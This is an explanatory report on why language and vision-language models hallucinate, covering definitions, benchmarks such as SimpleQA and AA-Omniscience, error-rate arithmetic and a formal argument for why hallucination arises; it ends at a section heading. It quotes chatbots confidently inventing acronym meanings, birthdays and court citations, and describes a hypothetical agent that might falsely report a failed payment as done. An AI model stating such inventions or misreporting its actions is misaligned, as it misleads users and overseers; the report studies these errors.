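# Why language and vision-language models state falsehoods, contradict themselves and describe things that are not there

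## What are these errors, and how do the models that make them work?

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, following probabilities it learned from a very large body of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on such models. Many current models also accept pictures, and researchers call these vision-language models. Their output is nearly always fluent, but some of it is false, some conflicts with an answer the same model gave earlier, and some misreports a document or picture that the user supplied. The usual name for these errors is hallucination, which different authors define in incompatible ways.

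For *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots in November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for. GPT-5 gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and added that it trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers are wrong, and Claude's doesn't fit the letters. None of the replies included an "I don't know" or a question about where the abbreviation came from. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, lecture notes by Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026), records two more answers from an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. One was the Pacific Gas and Electric Company, which doesn't fit the letters either, and the other was a nonexistent "Post Graduate Guidance Bureau",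 which does.

A model can also give contradictory answers to the same question. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the lead author, and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

When models describe pictures, their typical error is to mention an object that is not in the image. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) shows a photograph of a woman on the phone, which a captioning system of the time described as "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", although there is no bench in the photograph. The paper's term for this error, object hallucination, is still used.

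### How a model produces an answer

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. A common word is usually a single token, while a rare surname may take several. The model does not receive the letters inside a token as separate items, which helps explain one of the errors below.

At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The probability of a whole text is the product of the steps:

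p(w₁ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "given what came before". To write an answer, the software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Picking at random in proportion to the probabilities is called sampling. A setting named temperature, T, controls how adventurous the pick is: the software divides every score by T before the conversion. Suppose three candidates have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent at T = 1. At T = 0.5 they become about 78, 20 and 2 per cent. As T approaches zero the top candidate wins every time, and above 1 the differences flatten out.

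Low temperature makes answers more repeatable, which people sometimes mistake for making them more accurate. If the most likely continuation is false, a model at temperature zero will give the same false answer every time. When probability is spread thinly over many dates, three samples will tend to give three different dates, and DeepSeek-V3's birthday answers look much like this.

The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, the model sees a large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output) to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The penalty for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right token. The penalty is 0.69 if that probability was 50 per cent and 4.6 if it was 1 per cent. The text has no labels marking statements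 as true or false, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, so people often claim that this objective takes no account of truth.

Pretraining produces a base model, which mainly continues text. If given a question, it may well produce more questions instead of an answer. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, in which they train it on examples of good answers, human judgements about which of two answers is better, and rewards for results that a program can check. One aim of post-training is to reduce false statements, partly by teaching abstention (declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know").

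A trained model can draw facts from its parameters or from its context. The facts in its parameters come from training. Nobody can look one up there as in a reference book, and without further training they stop at the date when the data ends. Kalai and colleagues remark that a neural network stores publication titles less reliably than a plain database would, and chatbots have long been notorious for inventing references. The context includes the user's question, the conversation so far, and any documents, search results or pictures that come with it. The two sources can conflict, and much of the difficulty in defining these errors comes from deciding which source should take precedence.

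A picture has to become numbers before the language part can use it. In the most common design, the software cuts the image into a grid of small patches, and a component called the vision encoder turns the patches into lists of numbers. A small connecting network converts those lists into the format that the language part uses for tokens. The model then writes as described above, with each new word depending on the picture and on the words already written. It can write "bench" because the encoder's numbers suggest one, or because the words "sitting on a" make "bench" likely whatever the photograph contains. The second influence, the probabilities that the language part assigns from text alone, is called the language prior.

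### False, or merely unsupported?

From here on, hallucination means plausible output, stated as fact, that is false or that the supplied material does not support. Such output fails on factuality, which is agreement with the world, or on faithfulness, which is agreement with the text or image the model received. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) divides the errors this way, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still does. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) gives examples of each. A model that names Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia fails on factuality. A model that receives a passage about plastic harming marine life, and answers that the passage says plastic disrupts recycling in cities, fails on faithfulness.

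Most bad answers to questions about a document are both unsupported by the document and false, but some have only one of these faults. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) discusses a news article about the candidates for mayor of London. One system's summary mentioned the "2016" election, which was the right year even though the article never gives it. The same summary also invented a Conservative MP called Zac Goldwin. The paper defends additions like the year, arguing that a summary may use background knowledge as long as the result is true. But when the older systems it tested added information from outside the document, human judges found that over 90 per cent of it was wrong.

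*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the reverse case, a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars. If a model is asked where the games took place according to the document, the faithful answer is "Mars", and "Paris" is wrong even though the games really were held there.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, try to bring all this under one formula. An evaluator has to fix three things: a reference world W, meaning whatever counts as the truth for the task; a view V, the part of W that the model can see; and a conflict policy P, which settles what wins when sources disagree. A truth function T then marks each claim c in the output as true, false or unknown. For an input x, an output y hallucinates if

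there is at least one claim c in y with T(x, c) = false, given W and P.

In their opening example, a passage states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, but a model asked where he lives replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. This reply is a hallucination if W is the passage, but a correct answer if W is the real world. So a claim that some method "reduces hallucinations by 40%" means very little unless we know which W the testers used.

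Unlike the definition above, the formula labels a claim that nobody can check "unknown" and doesn't count it as an error. But a summary that adds an uncheckable detail is unfaithful to its source, so the stricter definition seems better for tasks that consist of reporting what a source says.

### "Intrinsic" and "extrinsic"

Much of the literature divides hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic ones, a distinction first applied to summaries. *Challenges in Domain-Specific Abstractive Summarization and How to Overcome them* (2023) gives the example of a document that reports an earthquake in 2020. A summary that dates the earthquake to 2015 contains an intrinsic hallucination, because it contradicts the document, and one that adds a flood contains an extrinsic hallucination, because the document doesn't mention a flood. Authors later extended the terms in different ways to chatbots, whose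 answers often can't be compared against a document.

| Work | Intrinsic | Extrinsic |
|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | Misrepresents information in the source document | Adds information that the document does not contain, true or false |
| Bang and colleagues | Contradicts the input, or lacks support in it | Inconsistent with the training data |
| Kalai and colleagues | Contradicts the user's prompt | Contradicts the training data or external reality |
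| Alansari and Luqman | Contradicts the source; their example is naming Dickens as the author of *Pride and Prejudice* | Adds something that the reference answer lacks |

The year 2016 in the London summary is extrinsic for Maynez and colleagues, because the article doesn't contain it, but intrinsic under a literal reading of the HalluLens definitions, because the input doesn't support it. The Dickens answer is intrinsic for Alansari and Luqman, but extrinsic for Kalai and colleagues if the question came without a document. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) makes the general point that the choice of definition affects what a benchmark measures. "Extrinsic hallucination rates" from different papers may therefore not be comparable unless the papers define the term the same way.

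Bang and colleagues have a reasonable argument for their version. A model whose training data ends in September 2023 will name Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics. They don't call this a hallucination, because the answer is out of date but matches everything the model learned. The remedies also differ, since abstaining prevents invented answers, while retrieving documents supplies knowledge the model lacks. However, outsiders can seldom inspect a commercial model's training data, and HalluLens has to assume that it includes Wikipedia. Outsiders can at least check whether an answer agrees with the world or with a supplied page. This report therefore uses the terms "factuality" and "faithfulness" from here on, and counts the Tokyo answer as a factuality error caused by stale data. It uses "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" only alongside the relevant author's definition.

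### Lies, slips, fiction and guesses

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes in order to mislead. The hard cases involve models that act as well as talk. Liu and colleagues describe a web agent that generates a plan to click "Submit" on a page with two buttons, "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". They class this as hallucination because the agent's representation of the page is wrong. If the agent then reported that the payment had gone through, and something inside the model had registered the failed click, the report would be much closer to a lie. The transcript would be the same whether or not the model had registered the failure. Liu and colleagues want to use "hallucination" only for wrong representations of the world, and to exclude cases where a model is internally uncertain but training has pushed it towards confident answers. Their formula can't make this distinction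 because it uses only the claims in the output.

A model makes a reasoning slip when it starts with the right information but reasons from it incorrectly. For example, a model that gives 50 for 5 + 5 × 5 has added before multiplying. Alansari and Luqman call this a hallucination, which seems to me too broad a use of the word.

Letter-counting errors are harder to classify. Kalai and colleagues asked chatbots how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, and other chatbots gave answers as high as 6 and 7. This report counts these as faithfulness errors because the replies misdescribe text that the user supplied. They also look like slips, since the prompt contained all the information needed and a model that reads tokens is badly equipped to count letters.

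Invention is not an error when a user asks for a story. Problems arise when it is unclear whether fiction is wanted. In another example from Liu and colleagues, a user states that Freedonia lies on the east coast above New York and asks for its capital. According to a retrieved document, Freedonia is a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film and has no real capital. The model answers "Freedstadt" and gives a population of two million. That would be fine in a story, but it is a hallucination as an answer to a question when the model has the document, even though the user's premise invited it.

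A guess that states its uncertainty, such as "Probably the 1840s, but I'm not sure", may be wrong without misleading anyone, so some authors use the word hallucination only for confident errors. But the hedge has to cover the doubtful part. GPT-5's reply about PGGB began with the caveat that the letters can stand for different things depending on context, then presented an invented phrase as one of the most common meanings. The hedge covered only which meaning the user wanted, not whether the phrase existed.

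### Hallucination, confabulation or bullshit

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a vivid perception without an external stimulus, according to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026). Computer-vision researchers used the word in a positive sense, for programs that add plausible detail to a blurred face. Translation researchers then applied it to output unrelated to the source sentence, and the meaning spread from there to false statements in general.

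Critics object that "hallucination" implies a perceiver. *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (2024) reports that Smith and colleagues argued in 2023 for "confabulation", the medical term for false memories that a patient produces without meaning to deceive. That term fits the birthday and PGGB answers fairly well, because in both the model fills a gap with something plausible. But it also implies a memory and a kind of sincerity, and it fits the bench example less well because the photograph was available the whole time.

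"Bullshit" is also a technical term, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used for speech produced without concern for whether it is true. The philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater applied it to language models in 2024. On their view, a model's correct answers are bullshit as much as its wrong ones, and are true more or less by accident. The term therefore applies to everything the model writes, while the other two terms describe only its failures. It is debatable whether it still fits a model whose developers have rewarded it for correct answers and for abstaining.

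Liu and colleagues consider it unrealistic to replace the term "hallucination" now, and they are probably right. This report keeps the word as a label for the output, without suggesting that the model perceives anything.

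## How are factual errors counted, and how common are they?

Factual errors are easiest to count when each question has one short answer and the model cannot search the web. Testers ask the model a few thousand such questions, compare each reply with a reference answer, and mark it right, wrong or not attempted. Researchers call these tests closed-book because the model can use only information stored in its parameters during training.

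The best-known test is SimpleQA, which Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2024. It has 4,326 questions, and the team favoured questions that OpenAI's models of the time got wrong. Two people had to arrive at the same answer independently before a question was included. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives a typical example: on which US television station did the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect* debut? The wording is simple, but few documents mention the fact, so a model may well not have learned it. An older test, TruthfulQA, covers popular misconceptions.

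SimpleQA contains some wrong reference answers, near-duplicate questions and an uneven mix of topics. In 2025, Haas and colleagues at Google reduced it to a cleaner set of 1,000 questions called SimpleQA Verified.

The test with the most current results is AA-Omniscience, from Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates commercial models. Its original 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). An automated agent wrote them from authoritative publications, then revised or dropped the bad ones. For example, it narrowed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to a Privy Council case decided in 2020, because the original question had many possible answers. It dropped a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because that tests knowledge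 of a web page rather than of programming.

Before each question, the prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. A second language model then grades the reply. One question is about the heating value of coal coke, to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. A reply of "24.8" is correct, "25" partially correct and "28.0" incorrect. If the model replies that it would need to check a reliable table, the grader marks the question as not attempted.

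### Two models, two rankings

Suppose a model gets c questions right, p partly right and i wrong, and abstains on a. With N for the total, the usual measures are:

accuracy = c / N

abstention rate = a / N

error rate = i / N

attempted accuracy = c / (c + p + i)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / N

SimpleQA has no "partially correct" grade, so p is zero there. AA-Omniscience's headline figure is the net score, which runs from −100 to 100 and is zero for a model that is right as often as it is wrong.

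Kalai and colleagues compare two small OpenAI models, o4-mini and its successor GPT-5-thinking-mini, on SimpleQA. The first three rows of the table are their figures, and the other rows are calculated from them.

| Measure | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24% | 22% |
| Abstention rate | 1% | 52% |
| Error rate | 75% | 26% |
| Attempted accuracy | 24% | 46% |
| Net score | −51 | −4 |

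GPT-5-thinking-mini is slightly less accurate than o4-mini, but it gives wrong answers to about one question in four, compared with three in four for o4-mini. This is because o4-mini guesses at nearly all the questions it doesn't get right, while GPT-5-thinking-mini declines to answer about two thirds of them. A leaderboard that lists only accuracy would rank o4-mini higher despite its additional errors.

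Attempted accuracy has the opposite weakness, because a model could score 100% by correctly answering only the question it was surest of. Wei and colleagues therefore used the harmonic mean of accuracy and attempted accuracy, which is low whenever either is low. By that measure, GPT-5-thinking-mini scores about 30 and o4-mini about 24.

The net score depends on how much a wrong answer costs. In AA-Omniscience a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses one, and abstaining earns nothing. If a model has a probability q of being right, its expected gain from answering is q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1, which is positive only when q is above one half. With a penalty of k points the threshold becomes k / (1 + k), so a penalty of 9 makes answering worthwhile only above 90 per cent. Plain accuracy is the case k = 0, where any guess is worth making. (Some proposed tests would tell the model the penalty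 in advance, an arrangement called an open rubric.)

A model that abstained on every question would get a net score of zero, which Jackson and colleagues admit would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested. They think such a model is rare in practice, since the most cautious model in their study still attempted 42 per cent of the questions and the next most cautious attempted 65 per cent.

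### What does a "hallucination rate" divide by?

Testers can calculate a model's "hallucination rate" in at least three ways. They can divide its wrong answers by all questions, by the questions it attempted, or by the replies that were not correct, including those where it declined to answer. On SimpleQA, these methods give 75, 76 and 99 per cent for o4-mini, and 26, 54 and 33 per cent for GPT-5-thinking-mini.

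AA-Omniscience uses the last of these. Both the original paper and the current results page define the rate as

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

so correct answers don't enter the calculation at all. The figure shows how often a model gives a false answer when it fails to give the right one. To get the share of all questions on which the model is wrong, multiply the rate by one minus the accuracy.

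GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57 per cent, on the list that Artificial Analysis showed in April 2026. If a model with that accuracy has a hallucination rate of 86 per cent, it gives wrong answers to 86 per cent of the 43 per cent of questions it does not answer correctly, or about 37 per cent of all questions. The 86 per cent cannot be a share of all questions, because the model answers 57 per cent of them correctly.

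Voss (2026) makes this mistake in the news article *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, writing that Grok 4.2 hallucinated on roughly 22 per cent of the questions in this test. The 22 per cent listed in April for a version of Grok 4.20 was its hallucination rate as defined above, so its share of wrong answers among all questions must have been smaller.

A low hallucination rate also doesn't show that a model knows much. In August 2026 the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' list, 1 per cent, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model that knows little can get a rate this low by declining to answer nearly every question. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company's Intelligence Index now gives two thirds of the AA-Omniscience marks for accuracy and one third for the absence of hallucination, so a model that declined every question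 would still get a third of the marks.

### Calibration

Unlike these measures, calibration uses the model's confidence in each answer. It is the agreement between that confidence and how often the model is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 70 per cent confidence, 70 per cent of them are correct. Testers group answers by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. If a model has an average confidence of 90 per cent on a group of 200 answers and 140 are correct, its accuracy is 70 per cent, so it is overconfident by 20 points in that group. The usual summary is the average gap across all groups, weighted by the number of answers in each.

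A model's confidence can be measured from its own statement, the probabilities it gives to tokens, or how often it repeats an answer. Wei and colleagues asked a model the same SimpleQA question 100 times and used the frequency of the most common answer as the model's confidence. These three measures may disagree.

A model can be perfectly calibrated without helping users identify its wrong answers. Yona and colleagues describe one that is right 60 per cent of the time and attaches a confidence of 60 per cent to every answer. Identifying the wrong answers requires discrimination, the ability of a confidence signal to separate individual right answers from wrong ones.

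Jackson and colleagues use "calibration" more loosely. They say models with low hallucination rates have strong calibration, although their test records no confidence figures. The test measures willingness to abstain, which may reflect good self-knowledge or just general caution.

### The figures for 2025 and 2026

When AA-Omniscience appeared in November 2025, only three models had a net score above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest, 4.8. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39 per cent each, but GPT-5 in its "high" setting had a hallucination rate of 81 per cent, so it gave wrong answers to about half of the questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of only 16 per cent, but it gave wrong answers to only about 22 per cent of the questions.

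The newest results come from Artificial Analysis' page *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which covers a revision from October 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68 per cent. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4 per cent, followed by Carbon with 11 per cent. The page doesn't give wrong answers as a share of all questions, but this can be calculated from the published figures. The table marks calculated values with "about".

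| Model and setting | Test version | Accuracy | Net score | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | v1, November 2025 | 39% | about −10 | 81% | about 49% |
| Grok 4 | v1, November 2025 | 39% | about 0 | 64% | about 39% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | v1, November 2025 | 36% | 4.8 | about 49% | about 31% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | v1, November 2025 | 16% | about −6 | 26% | about 22% |
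| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | v1.1, autumn 2026 | 68% | 46 | about 69% | about 22% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | v1.1, autumn 2026 | about 59% | 54 | 11% | about 5% |

The leading models of autumn 2026 differ by a factor of four or more in how often they give false answers on this test. Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Carbon, but it is wrong on more than 20 per cent of them, compared with about 5 per cent for Carbon. Argon is wrong on fewer than 4 per cent of the questions, whatever its accuracy.

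Carbon's lead in the net score depends on the penalty for wrong answers. If each wrong answer subtracted half a point instead of a whole one, Carbon and Fable 5.1 would be about level, and with a smaller penalty Fable 5.1 would score higher. A lawyer who has to rely on an answer without checking it should want a much larger penalty, while someone looking for leads to check might accept a smaller one.

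Voss gives Carbon a hallucination rate of 4.2 per cent, but the rate on Artificial Analysis' own page is 11 per cent. Voss probably mixed up Carbon and Argon, since 4.2 would round to Argon's 4 per cent.

Scores on the two versions of the test are not directly comparable. For v1.1, Artificial Analysis removed the 600 questions it had published and others that had become too easy, corrected some and added new ones, for a total of 3,000. Most models score lower on the new set. The original set allows a fairer comparison over time. On that set, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5 an accuracy of 65 per cent and a net score of 43 in August 2026, which means about 22 per cent of its answers were wrong. Compared with Claude 4.1 Opus nine months earlier, accuracy had risen by 29 points, but the share of wrong answers had fallen by only about 9 points. There were fewer questions that Fable 5 didn't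 answer correctly, but it gave false answers to a larger share of them, so the hallucination rate rose from about 49 to about 63 per cent. Part of that rise may be because the questions a stronger model still misses are presumably harder.

This fits an argument by Yona and colleagues that most gains in closed-book accuracy have come from models storing more facts, not from models getting better at recognizing which facts they lack. They plotted 2025 SimpleQA Verified results, comparing each model's accuracy on all questions with its accuracy on the questions it attempted. The two are equal for a model that never abstains, and they were nearly equal for most leading models. The models with higher accuracy on attempted questions abstained often and had lower overall accuracy. No model came close to scoring high on both.

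Google's recent models have changed differently, giving fewer wrong answers at almost the same accuracy. Artificial Analysis listed Gemini 3 Pro at 56 per cent accuracy and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 55, but the hallucination rate fell by 38 points, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Out of every hundred questions, that is about 17 fewer wrong answers and only one fewer right answer. Carbon goes further. Leaving partial answers aside, it attempts a little under two thirds of the questions and gets about 93 per cent of those right. Models can therefore become much more reliable without learning many new facts, though these totals don't show how many correct answers Carbon withheld.

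None of these percentages is the chance that a chatbot's next answer will be false. Artificial Analysis chose questions that only an expert could answer, tried them on leading models to make sure they were hard enough, and barred search. People mostly ask easier questions, and many chatbots can look up the answers. On the other hand, the test told models to answer only when confident, which few users do.

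### Bad questions and bad graders

Mistakes in a test's questions or reference answers can distort the error rate it measures. For SimpleQA, a third person answered a random sample of 1,000 questions and agreed with the reference answers about 94 per cent of the time. After examining the disagreements, Wei and colleagues estimated that around 3 per cent of the questions were faulty. Faulty questions could account for much of the measured error if a model is wrong on 5 per cent of the questions, but very little if it is wrong on 75 per cent.

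Selecting difficult questions can make this worse. Good models will appear to fail a question whose reference answer is wrong, so a filter that keeps the questions models fail will tend to keep it. The human checks on SimpleQA and the automated revisions in AA-Omniscience should catch many such cases, but v1.1 still corrected questions that were ambiguous or had errors.

The grader is another source of error. Jackson and colleagues compared four language models with human graders and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed most closely with the humans. v1.1 uses GPT-5.6 Luna as the grader. Changing the grader can change scores even if the tested models stay the same. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the graders for its overall index in August, scores rose slightly.

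Small grading mistakes matter most for the models that make the fewest errors. If a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 2 wrong and declines 48, its hallucination rate (wrong answers as a share of wrong and declined answers combined) is 2 / 50, or 4 per cent. If the grader wrongly rejects just one of the 50 correct answers, the rate becomes 3 / 51, or nearly 6 per cent. A difference between 4 and 6 per cent may therefore reflect grading mistakes more than a difference between the models.

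Chance matters less, at least for the total, since the net score barely moved when Jackson and colleagues ran the full test ten times on a sample of models. Leaked questions don't seem to be distorting v1.1 scores either. Artificial Analysis publishes some of the questions and keeps the rest private. A large advantage on the published questions would have suggested memorisation, but across 86 models the average difference in net score between the two sets was 0.2 points.

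Leaderboards can also contain mistakes. In March 2026 Artificial Analysis listed a hallucination rate of 0 per cent for the reasoning version of Claude 4.1 Opus. The zero looks like missing data, because the November paper implies a rate of about 49 per cent for Claude 4.1 Opus.

### Long answers

Most real answers run to several paragraphs, in which true and false statements sit side by side. A single mark of right or wrong would be too crude for a biography with thirty correct details and three invented ones. In 2023 Sewon Min and colleagues published FActScore, a method that splits the text into atomic facts, meaning short statements that each contain one piece of information. "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes" becomes three of them: where she was born, when she was born, and what she won. A grader then looks for each one in a reference source, which was Wikipedia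 in the original work. The score is the share that the source supports:

FActScore = supported facts / all facts in the answer

Min and colleagues first had people do this by hand for biographies written by several models. In 2023, ChatGPT scored 58 per cent. They then automated the procedure with a retrieval system and a language model, and the automated scores were within 2 percentage points of the human ones.

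A model can score well on this measure by writing only a few safe sentences, so Min and colleagues added a penalty for very short answers. In 2024, Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented SAFE, a system that checks each claim with Google Search instead of relying on Wikipedia, along with a score that also rewards completeness. The tester chooses K, the number of supported facts a reader would want. Precision is the share of claims that the search results support, and recall is the number of supported claims divided by K, up to a maximum of 1. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two. With K at 64, an answer with 40 supported and 10 unsupported claims has a precision of 0.80, a recall of 0.63 and a score of about 0.70.

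Every step in such a system can go wrong. The splitter may produce a fragment such as "he won it twice", which nobody can check without the surrounding text. It may also treat an opinion or a piece of advice as a fact. VeriScore, a later method, addresses this by extracting only verifiable claims. The search may miss the relevant page, so a true but obscure statement counts as unsupported. SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72 per cent of about 16,000 claims. Its developers re-examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE correct in 76, so the human labels also contained many errors.

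These scores also depend on whether errors are counted by claim or by answer. Suppose 99 per cent of a model's claims are true and errors occur independently. An answer with 50 claims then has a 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent, chance of containing no error, so the error rate is 1 per cent by claim but about 39 per cent by answer. Which figure matters depends on the use. In a legal benchmark from the company Harvey, models draft legal work from a set of source files. Artificial Analysis scores its version by document, and a draft that meets every other requirement gets no credit if it contains one material hallucination.

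### Invented cases in court

Some errors come to light without any test because someone relied on them in public. The best-known examples are court filings that cite nonexistent cases. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, maintains a public database of court decisions that deal with such material. Voss reports 1,598 such US court cases by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier, and credits the count to an unnamed public tracker. The article's mistake about Gemini is a reason for some caution about the exact number. Even an accurate count wouldn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI, or how many of the citations in them were real. The count also leaves out inventions that lawyers caught before filing and those that no judge or opponent noticed. It could rise because more people use chatbots or courts check more carefully,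 even while the models improve. It also counts each case once, however many errors the case involves. In one case Voss describes, two attorneys had to pay more than $110,000 over briefs with 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations.

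## Why does learning from correct text still produce false statements?

A popular explanation is that pretraining teaches language models to write what sounds right, and that their statements are true only by luck.

An early form of the argument concerned meaning. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate by it, which is usually about something outside language. They argue that a system given only text cannot learn this relation, because it receives only the expressions. They imagine an octopus that taps an undersea cable and follows the typed conversation of two people stranded on separate islands. It is very good at statistics and learns to predict one islander's replies, then cuts the cable and takes his place. It manages small talk, but when a bear chases the other islander and she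 asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it has nothing useful to offer, because it has never connected the words with actual sticks or bears. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a similar plea.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, apply the argument to truth. They are confident that ChatGPT produces "soft" bullshit, which requires no intent to mislead. They are more tentative about "hard" bullshit, an attempt to mislead people about what the speaker is doing, because attributing it to ChatGPT means treating the program as having intentions. Frankfurt's own definition, quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, requires deception about what the speaker is doing, so soft bullshit is a looser notion than his. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* objects that the concept doesn't fit a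 system that is not an agent.

The argument correctly assumes that the training objective contains no term for truth. It also assumes that a model trained on such an objective can be right only by accident, which doesn't follow. Suppose a text gives someone's birthday as 3 July. A model with no information about the person spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates and incurs a penalty of −log(1/365), or about 5.9, while a model that has stored the date incurs almost none. Most people who write about capitals, dates and boiling points get them right, so a model can't predict their text well without storing many truths. Kalai and colleagues point out that a perfect predictor of error-free text would never state a falsehood.

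This reply doesn't settle whether the model understands anything. The octopus could learn that "Paris" follows "the capital of France is" without connecting either phrase to a place, and the sentence would still be true. The reply also depends on the text being accurate, because the same penalty teaches a model to repeat common mistakes. But indifference to truth explains the pattern of errors poorly. Chatbots seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong but often invent birthdays for obscure people, although the training objective is the same for both.

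### A good forecast can make a false statement

The statistical explanation starts from the difference between predicting text and asserting it. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give the example "Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday". People write many sentences like this, so a good predictor has to assign them a reasonable share of probability. In phone autocomplete, it would be right to suggest "sandwich" after "tuna". But if the same model writes such sentences from scratch, nearly all of them will be false, because it cannot distinguish lunches that took place from ones that did not.

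Similarly, a probability of 1/365 for each date is a well-calibrated forecast of an unknown birthday. But when the software samples one date and prints it, the reader gets a statement with no sign of uncertainty and a 364 in 365 chance of being wrong.

Kalai and Vempala proved a version of this in 2024. They generalised it with two of Kalai's colleagues at OpenAI in the September 2025 preprint, which *Nature* published in revised form in April 2026.

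### Comparing writing with an easier task

The proof compares writing a text with judging whether a finished text is valid. Let X be the set of all plausible texts. It has two parts: V, the valid texts, and E, the texts with at least one error. The symbols |V| and |E| stand for the number of texts in each, and an honest "I don't know" counts as valid. The training text follows a probability distribution p. To show that bad data is not the only cause, the proof assumes that p gives no probability to errors. The trained model has its own distribution, p̂, and its error rate is the total probability it gives to errors:

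err = p̂(E)

Any language model can be used to classify texts as valid or as errors. In each round of a test, a coin toss decides where the text comes from. On heads, it is drawn from p, and the right answer is "valid". On tails, it is drawn from E, where each error has probability 1/|E|, and the right answer is "error". A text x is classified as valid if p̂(x) is above 1/|E| and as an error otherwise. The share of rounds in which this classification is wrong is err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid".

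Kalai and colleagues prove that for every model

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last symbol, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration. Let A be the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above the cut-off. δ is the absolute difference between p̂(A), the share of the model's output that falls in A, and p(A), the share of the training text that falls in A.

The proof handles texts above and below the cut-off separately. An error above the cut-off gets the wrong verdict. It comes up in the quiz with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model writes it with probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as high. Below the cut-off, the wrong verdicts are on valid texts. If these make up a share m of the training text, they come up in m/2 of the rounds. The model gives texts below the cut-off a total probability of at least m − δ. Very little of this can go to valid texts, because there are at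 most |V| of them and none gets more than 1/|E|. So at least m − δ − |V|/|E| goes to errors. Adding the two parts gives the bound.

Suppose a model is asked for a person's birthday, and the training text always gives the right date. The valid replies are that date and "I don't know", and the other 364 dates are errors, so |V|/|E| is 2/364. The table shows what the formula gives for three possible models.

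| Model | Wrong verdicts (err_iiv) | δ | Lower bound on error rate | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates | 50% | 0 | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Always gives the right date | 0% | 0 | none | 0% |
| Always replies "I don't know" | 50% | 1 | none | 0% |

The model that always abstains can't pick out the right date either, but it avoids errors by departing completely from the training text, so its δ is 1. A model that can't tell valid answers from wrong ones can therefore avoid errors only with a large δ.

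### Why pretraining tends to make δ small

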